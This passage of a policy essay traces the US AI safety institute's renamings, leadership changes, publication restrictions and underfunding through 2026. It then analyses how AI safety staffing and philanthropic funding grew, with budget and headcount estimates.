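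Some dismissed federal workers soon got their jobs back. A California court had ruled that the personnel office lacked authority to order dismissals at other agencies, and the National Science Foundation had begun reinstating people by the time NIST acted. One NIST employee complained to reporters that the agency seemed to think the ruling didn't apply to it. Axios doubted that many scientists would want to return, since private employers were eager to hire them. There is no record of whether anyone from the institute was dismissed and came back.

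Kelly's departure, the best documented, was voluntary. She announced it in early February, about two weeks before the first reports of layoffs. In her farewell post she wrote that no group in the government could match the institute's technical skill. She was not a neutral judge, but the companies' willingness to work with the institute gives her claim some support. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year to run a private standards body, so both the institute and its parent agency lacked permanent leaders when the cuts began.

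"Gutted" was therefore the wrong word for what NIST did in March 2025, although it was a fair description of the plan Axios's sources reported. The institute had lost its director and perhaps some support staff. Its staff had also spent several weeks expecting it to disappear, which can prompt people to take other jobs even if they are never dismissed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions later departures but gives no numbers.

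### "Safety" leaves the name

In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft announcement would rename the institute but keep its responsibilities largely the same. A few days later, Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety".

The institute had never limited anyone, since its standards and its agreements with companies were voluntary. Lutnick nevertheless presented the change as a break with the past. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in a statement quoted by Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. At an awards ceremony a week before the announcement, he had described the unit as the place to find out whether someone had checked a model and found it safe. "And we're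 not going to regulate it," he added, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The centre's tasks changed more than its powers. It would still test models and help companies write voluntary standards. It would also work with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others on evaluations, and represent the United States abroad against what the Commerce Department called burdensome foreign regulation. The Institute for Progress describes the new mandate as more focused on national security and developments in other countries.

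MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had condemned the planned layoffs in February. The group's relief is understandable, since the unit still existed and still tested models. The group also had a reason to stress continuity, because it wanted the unit to keep doing its old work and had little to gain from saying that work was over.

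By March 2026 the centre's emphasis had moved further. In a presentation to its advisers, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only secure deployment comes close to the question Christiano had joined the institute to work on, whether a model might do serious harm that its makers didn't intend.

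Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or disinformation. The institute did not shrink as a result, so dropping "safety" from a name is by itself weak evidence of contraction.

### Models tested and agreements signed

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 after the renaming, gave the centre many more tasks, including bringing AI specialists into government, developing tests, monitoring new US and foreign models, and sharing what it learned with agencies and companies. The plan only made recommendations and provided no funding.

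That September the centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, and reported shortcomings and security risks. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Such reports can help a business choose between a free Chinese model and a paid American one when it has no means of checking either for security flaws.

Later in the spring the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they provide for evaluations before models are released. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they also cover tests after release and joint research, and build on earlier partnerships that the centre had renegotiated to follow Lutnick's directions.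 xAI, Musk's company, was a new signatory and had stayed out of the institute's work under Biden.

In March 2026 the centre also invited AI experts to express interest in joining as its work expanded (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). An invitation is weak evidence of hiring, and the centre has not published how many people it took on. Still, it had more partners and tasks in the spring of 2026 than in early 2025, which is hard to reconcile with descriptions of a severely reduced agency. "Stalled growth" is a better description, because the centre's work had grown much faster than its budget.

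### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the centre. Burns was first author of the Superalignment team's weak-to-strong study and had since worked at Anthropic.

Burns was "hired and then fired within days" as director, according to ABC News. Mitchell, a reporter for the conservative Daily Signal, wrote that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. The department thanked Burns and said it had decided to move in a different direction.

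It gave no further reason. Mitchell noted that Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models, and that the defense secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk. Burns's past employment at Anthropic may well have cost him the job, but this is an inference. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model at the time, so the government was not avoiding the company altogether.

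Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned after about three months. A Commerce official then told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). Commerce had not mentioned this in its April statement, which introduced Fall as the scientific leader the country needed to "lead the world in evaluating frontier AI models".

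Arvind Raman, an engineer who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head while keeping his main job. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

The damage from this turnover is hard to measure, but companies share unreleased models with people they trust, and each new director has to earn that trust again. A senior researcher considering leaving a well-paid job for the centre would also have noticed what happened to Burns. Frazier's 2025 warning about recruitment concerned dismissed junior staff, but it applies even more to a director.

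### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, but not the centre, to build a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The order also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

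A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the move had intensified an argument in Washington over who should assess powerful AI.

Some secrecy is defensible. Attackers may learn from a report that explains how a model broke into a network, and foreign governments can learn where to look from one that lists the weak points of American models. But the centre could report that a model has a dangerous capability and keep the method classified, which would still warn the companies and agencies that have to defend themselves.

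In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre release its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help outside researchers build better tests, and that the DeepSeek evaluations had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential, and wanted the agency to work with the centre while the centre kept its public role.

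ABC News's report in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST's list of the centre's news includes an item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August, more than two months after the reported order. The list also includes advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI, and draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI increases people's ability to do harm. ABC News also reported that Congress began asking in August why publication had stopped, but Budd's letter shows that at least one member had asked two months earlier.

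The most likely explanation is that the order covered leading American models but not Chinese models or general guidance, though the administration might instead have relaxed it over the summer. If the first explanation is right, the centre can tell the public about flaws in Chinese models but not in leading American ones. Because the most capable models are American, the public would then learn least about the models that could do the most damage.

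The centre never had the power to delay a release. It put pressure on companies mainly through publication, so an order of this kind takes away much of its authority even if no testers lose their jobs.

### What $10 million buys

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026, and half of the Technology Modernization Fund loan brings the year's total to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress compared that total with the cost of the tasks in the AI Action Plan and produced two estimates.

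A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, and write some standards, but would have little time for industry or foreign governments. An "equipped" centre, able to do everything in the plan, would cost $84 million.

The think tank's researchers talked to people at leading AI testing organizations, estimated how many staff each task needed and compared the totals with similar bodies, including the British institute. They assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal scale, and a full cost of about $350,000 per person. They then added 10% for other overheads, and on top of that 10% for contractors and 8% for computing power. From those rates one can work out the yearly cost of employing one person:

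*$350,000 × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) ≈ $454,000*

Dividing each proposed budget by that cost gives a rough idea of the staff it could support.

| Budget | Amount per year | Staff at these rates |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | up to $10M | 22 |
| The same, plus half the loan | about $15M | 33 |
| Bill passed by the House Science Committee | $20M | 44 |
| Limited centre, as estimated | $26M | 57 |
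| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27M | 59 |
| Equipped centre, as estimated | $84M | 185 |
| Amendment offered and withdrawn | $100M | 220 |

These figures are illustrative. The Institute for Progress says its single salary figure is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers, and the centre may employ more people on lower pay. The 8% for computing may also be too low. On a budget of $10 million it comes to less than $700,000, which would cover few long tests of the largest models if the centre had to pay for them itself.

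The think tank was arguing for a bigger budget, so its estimates deserve some suspicion. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored a bill on the centre, proposed an even higher figure, and the administration's own request for 2027, $27 million, is almost the same as the think tank's estimate for a limited centre. Of that, $11 million would continue existing work and $16 million would pay for rapid tests of new models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of progress. The administration wrote the request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models whose skill at cyberattacks alarmed officials in the spring of 2026.

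Congress has moved slowly. The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for Obernolte's bill, which would write the centre into law and give it a third new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill authorizes $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

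An authorization permits spending, but Congress must provide the money in a separate appropriation, and a committee vote comes before either. In November, more than a month into fiscal 2027, ABC News still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, so the centre had apparently not received the larger sum.

Legal status may be as valuable to the centre as the money. One administration created the centre and another chose to keep it, but a future commerce secretary could close it. A law would make closing it much harder, though a president could still neglect the centre.

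The administration could also increase the centre's funding without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress estimates that managers can redirect roughly 70% of it. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of the redirectable money. NIST's other laboratories would lose the same amount, which may explain why NIST hasn't moved the money.

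Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year, close to the estimate for an equipped American centre. ABC News puts the American centre's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

The Institute for Progress says the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of the government's budget. That looks too high, though the think tank may have used a narrower measure of British spending. British public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year and US federal spending about $7 trillion, so the equivalent of Britain's £66 million would be roughly $350 million. Absolute amounts are a better comparison, because testing a model costs about the same in London as in Washington. In absolute terms, the United States, home to most leading AI companies, spends about an eighth as much on its main testing body as Britain does.

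### A second renaming

In autumn 2026 the unit became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name followed an executive order requiring the whole executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported. The government uses the term for all AI, not only the superintelligence that OpenAI's Superalignment team meant.

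The new name probably took effect around the end of September. NIST last edited its general page on AI, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, and news agencies were using the centre's new name by 12 October. The mission barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the unit as industry's main point of contact for testing and research and as responsible for making voluntary agreements, with "SI" in place of "AI".

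The first renaming came with different priorities, but the second changed only the wording and should count for little in a tally of reorganizations of AI safety bodies.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

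Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the directorship. Budd seems to have known who was making the decisions, because he addressed his June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only sent Lutnick a copy.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The two accounts may describe one arrangement at different stages, or a formal move for three people and a looser one for everyone else. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

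Critics fear for the centre's independence. If a test shows that an American company's new model is dangerous, the president's advisers may have political reasons to play down or withhold the result, especially when the president wants the industry to grow and has asked it to police itself. A technical agency offers some protection because its scientists have professional reputations to defend and their managers are further from politics. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such jobs.

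Supporters of the move think few people in power were listening to the unit. A White House official told The Information that trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. Others think the attention could bring more money. This is a serious argument for a body with $10 million and no legal powers. If Kratsios hears that a model can break into power stations, he can telephone the company's chief executive the same day, whereas a NIST scientist with the same result would have to send it up through several layers of management.

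The two sides have partly different concerns, as critics worry about whether the findings will be honest and public, while supporters care about whether anyone acts on them. The centre may be gaining influence over decisions while losing the freedom to publish. Car crash tests, which the Associated Press offers as a comparison, avoid this problem because the federal traffic safety agency tests the cars, publishes the results and sets the standards itself, whereas testing is the only one of those jobs the AI centre has ever held securely.

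So far the evidence somewhat favours the critics. The reported restriction on publishing came after Kratsios and Cairncross became involved, and the promised benefits have yet to appear. The budget hasn't risen and the directorship is empty. Supporters could still be right, because the arrangement is only a few months old and an internal warning that led a company to fix a model might never become public.

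Responsibility has also become harder to trace. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, its acting head runs NIST, and its senior officials were due to report to two people in the White House. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's work on AI. If these officials disagree about whether a model is safe to release, it isn't clear whose view would prevail.

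The White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models, in which the centre has a part, might settle this. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

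## How the field's staff and funding changed while these groups shrank

The rest of the field grew while the American centre waited for a bigger budget and a director. According to the best-known public counts, about 400 people worked in AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Even OpenAI's staff losses in 2024 look small next to that growth. But the counts are rough, and a new graduate adds as much to them as a head of alignment.

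### How many people

*Estimating the current and future number of AI safety* counted 300 people in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. A later count by the same author, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), found about 600 in technical research and about 500 in other work. The figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one person.

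The 2025 count lists 67 active technical organizations and 49 others. The author estimated how many people worked at each from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and called the result "an intuitive guess". The totals depend heavily on these guesses. In 2022, for example, the Leverhulme Centre listed 21 research fellows, but the author counted five because many of the fellows worked mainly for other organizations.

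Some of the apparent growth comes from better counting, since the second list includes organizations that the first one missed. The two counts imply that technical staff grew by 26% a year and other staff by 71%. The author's growth models, fitted to the 2025 list alone, give slower rates of 21% and about 30%, which the table uses to fill in the years without a count.

| Year | Technical | Other | Total | Basis |
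|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 400 | Count made that year |
| 2022 | 340 | 230 | 570 | Worked back from 2025 |
| 2023 | 410 | 300 | 710 | Worked back from 2025 |
| 2024 | 500 | 380 | 880 | Worked back from 2025 |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 | Count made that year |
| 2026 | 730 | 650 | 1,380 | Projected from 2025 |

On these figures, the field roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the raw counts suggest it nearly tripled. The years in between are especially uncertain. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* about 18 months after the first count, the author suggested applying an earlier growth estimate of 28% a year to the whole field. That gives about 580 people, while the table implies nearly 800 for the same time.

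The 2025 count probably misses many people inside AI companies. It includes only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpreting models. It lists 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought the company's safety team already had more than 40. The author conceded that the company figures might be too low, and that many other employees might do some safety work alongside their main jobs.

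Another reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept rising with each revision, and calculated that the true number of technical researchers might be 50% to 100% above the current estimate, or 900 to 1,200. The author replied that a change of model explained part of the revisions, so this range may be too high. Still, a commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* knew of dozens of missing organizations, while the only overcount anyone found was one group listed twice.

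The new model also shows closures but no other contractions, because it gives each organization its 2025 size for every year since its founding. A group that shrank from 40 people to 20 appears to have always had 20. The technical list has three inactive organizations with 25 staff between them, fewer than the Future of Humanity Institute employed at its peak, though many of that institute's staff did not do technical work.

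### How much money

Philanthropic funding has grown faster than staff. Longterm Wiki (2026), a machine-written reference site, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at $336 million, an average of $42 million a year, though funding varied over that period and tightened in late 2022. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest. If the two sources classify grants in the same way, the funder gave more to AI safety in 2025 than in the previous eight years combined.

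Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety also rose, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The letter explains that more capable models had made safety experiments easier, and that the field now had plenty of useful research to pursue but was limited by funding and talent. Coefficient invited proposals on a list of research topics and simplified its approval process for them.

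The table gives the bulletin's estimates for funders with figures for both years. The last column counts only staff who work on AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 8 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 |
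| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2 |
| Manifund, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact | $6M | $30M | 4 |
| Total | $541M | $1,780M | 107 |

The 2026 figures are less reliable than the 2025 ones. Longview's was made by doubling an estimate for half a year, and the OpenAI Foundation had announced only $130 million in grants across all causes when the bulletin's compiler guessed $250 million for AI safety. Coefficient's $1 billion is the least certain, because in March its chief executive warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" in 2026. But even if Coefficient gave only $400 million again, the total would be $1.18 billion, more than twice the 2025 figure. The bulletin also counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another, though its compiler thinks the overlap is small.

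Coefficient provided 74% of the 2025 total, so the field still relied heavily on one funder, a weakness the FTX collapse had exposed. Its share should fall to 56% in 2026 if the forecasts hold, which would reduce that reliance. But the new money depends heavily on AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, and Coefficient expects the AI boom to produce many of the next large donors. A slump in the value of AI companies could reduce several funders' wealth at once, much as the fall in cryptocurrencies and technology shares did in 2022.

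Governments spend less on AI safety than philanthropists do, and most of their spending goes to a few institutes. Britain has backed its AI Security Institute with £360 million (about $480 million), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In October 2026 the British finance ministry promised the institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is nearly two years of the institute's current budget, and spreading it over three years would raise the annual budget by about 60%. The same package includes £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, which some people would count as AI safety and others as public health.

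### Groups that grew

The UK's AI Security Institute did not exist before 2023 and had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, The New York Times reported. That figure may be too low, because the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and also employs people in policy, operations and strategy. Either way, in under three years it grew to about five times the size of MIRI's research team at the start of 2020.

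The institute grew partly by hiring people away from other groups. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, led teams at AI companies before joining, according to the AI Security Institute. Other recruits, including some from British intelligence agencies, came from outside the field.

MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, brought in more outsiders. It began as a side project by students connected with Stanford, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By March 2026 it had a few dozen full-time staff and ran several cohorts of around 100 people a year, Coefficient wrote. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. According to its job advertisement *Recruiting Lead*, it plans to double in size by filling more than 40 posts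 within a year.

The research group Timaeus shows how quickly a small project can now grow. In August 2023 it received $143,000 from four regrantors, including the former MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger. It later merged with another group, Resolution, and received $160 million, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has ever made, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). The grant is larger than Coefficient's total funding for technical AI safety in 2025.

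Growth inside AI companies is much harder to document. The estimates of 30 and 40-odd people for Google DeepMind both date from 2025, so they disagree about the team's size and aren't evidence of growth. A company team can also grow while its share of the company shrinks. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, so a safety team there would have needed ten times as many people to keep the same share of staff.

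### Fourteen departures against a year of growth

OpenAI's long-term safety staff fell from about 30 to 16 in 2024, by Daniel Kokotajlo's count. According to the table of estimates, the number of technical researchers in the whole field rose by about 87 between 2023 and 2024. Dividing the loss by the growth gives:

*14 people ÷ 87 people a year ≈ 0.16 years, or about two months*

The field's net loss was even smaller relative to its growth. About a third of the best-known people who left OpenAI went on to work outside AI safety. If the same was true of all 14, the field lost about five people, as many as it added every three weeks.

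The figure of 87 is net of departures, so more than 87 people must have joined the field that year. The model behind it wouldn't reflect OpenAI's loss, because OpenAI was still an active organization in 2025. Neither problem changes the basic result that newcomers easily outnumbered the people who left.

The result changes a great deal if we count experience instead of people. If the five people who left the field had five years of relevant experience each, and the 87 newcomers had six months each, the field lost 25 years of experience and gained 43.5. It would then need about seven months of growth to replace the lost experience, compared with three weeks to replace the lost headcount.

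Even a count of total years of experience treats ten newcomers with six months each as equal to one researcher with five years, which few people who have run a research team would accept. The newcomers also need someone to teach them. If each experienced researcher can supervise four juniors, losing five of them removes 20 training places, which slows the hiring meant to make up for the loss.

Coefficient lost rare skills while it grew. In 2025 it directed more money than ever and hired many people, but Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of its longest-serving specialists in AI strategy, left. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, was glad that other organizations could now offer such people a good place to work. He also felt a growing need for researchers who could turn big ideas into plans for grants. Hiring more people in communications and fundraising did not meet that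 need, and Berger said that rebuilding an AI research team might be a priority for 2026.

### What the next employer cannot replace

Researchers who leave an AI company for an outside evaluator depend on the access the evaluator can negotiate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic when it assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

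METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, to say whether its findings depended on them, and to publish its main conclusions about risk. That let it report far more than an outsider could learn from a released model. But other researchers can't check those conclusions without the evidence, so they have to take much of what METR reports on trust.

The UK institute has a similar problem. The New York Times reported that it has no regulatory power and that companies don't tell it how they train their leading models. A safety researcher who moves there from OpenAI can no longer see how a fault got into a model or argue for training the next one differently.

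The move has advantages too, because the researcher gains a view of the whole industry and a public voice. The institute tests models from several companies, and it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos for safety. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its testers also got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours of work. They report such weaknesses to the companies, which try to fix them. Whether the field benefits overall depends largely on whether companies keep cooperating.

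### Too few people to supervise the rest

Growth depended on having enough supervisors as well as enough money. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders across the field. John Teichman, who did all the interviews, concluded that technical organizations had plenty of promising junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. Organizations therefore hired mainly people who could work almost independently from the start, and rejected applicants who might have become just as good after a year of training.

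Such an organization can have money, work and willing applicants and still be unable to grow. Teichman also found that some larger organizations had room for more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

The evidence is limited because MATS chose whom to interview based on its own knowledge of the field, spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research, and presented the results as impressions without statistics. But the main finding is more believable because MATS trains junior researchers and so has a reason to play down the difficulty of placing them.

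*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), based on an earlier round of 31 interviews, suggests that the shortage starts to cause problems when organizations reach about ten people. Organizations smaller than that mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments, while those with 10 to 30 people also gave priority to strong communicators and managers. A group of 25 usually can't manage itself informally the way a group of six can, so a field full of growing organizations needs many managers at about the same time.

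80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) says research managers are scarce because the job requires both some knowledge of the field and experience managing people, and most people who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage someone else's. 80,000 Hours thinks project managers and executive coaches could do the job well without being great researchers. If it is right, part of the shortage comes from employers recruiting from the wrong groups. MIRI could have used such people when it failed to find anyone to run its Visible Thoughts Project.

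AI may make the shortage worse. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers got far more out of AI coding tools than junior engineers did, because they noticed badly designed code that juniors often accepted. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. An organization that hires fewer juniors saves money now but trains fewer of the senior people it will need later. MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well the predictions in the 2024 report had held up, so these forecasts may be wrong.

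### Pay, government rules and grantmakers' time

AI companies pay safety researchers far more than anyone else can. Berger wrote that some people Coefficient tried to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at the companies, in jobs they considered about as useful. He did not intend to match those salaries, but was considering higher pay at Coefficient and expected to help other AI safety groups raise theirs. Raises would use up some of the new money without adding anyone to the field, though they might keep experienced people from leaving nonprofits.

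The UK institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The New York Times reported that many of its staff turned down offers worth millions to join, and that some think of the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Even if it hires well, an institute that relies on people accepting lower pay temporarily may have to replace much of its expertise every few years.

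Government rules add further obstacles. The AI Security Institute says it built a "unique structure within the government so we can operate like a startup", which implies that its founders did not think ordinary civil service procedures would work. Applicants for a job leading part of a team that tests safety controls can still expect technical tests and separate conversations with staff, the team leader and senior managers, according to the institute's *Sub Team Lead*, though a technology company might ask as much. The American centre also has a cap on how many technical experts it can hire.

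Funders are short of people too. According to Coefficient, creating a new organization takes far more of a grantmaker's time per dollar than giving more to an existing one, but can do more for the field in the long run. It planned to hire about 70 people across all its causes in 2026, and was willing to let its AI giving grow slowly that year if this led to more growth later. The OpenAI Foundation has two people working on AI safety grants. If they give away $250 million in 2026, each will handle $125 million, almost nine times as much as each of Coefficient's AI staff would even if Coefficient gave $1 billion. They would have little time to look for unknown groups, and would probably give most of the money in large grants to well-known organizations.
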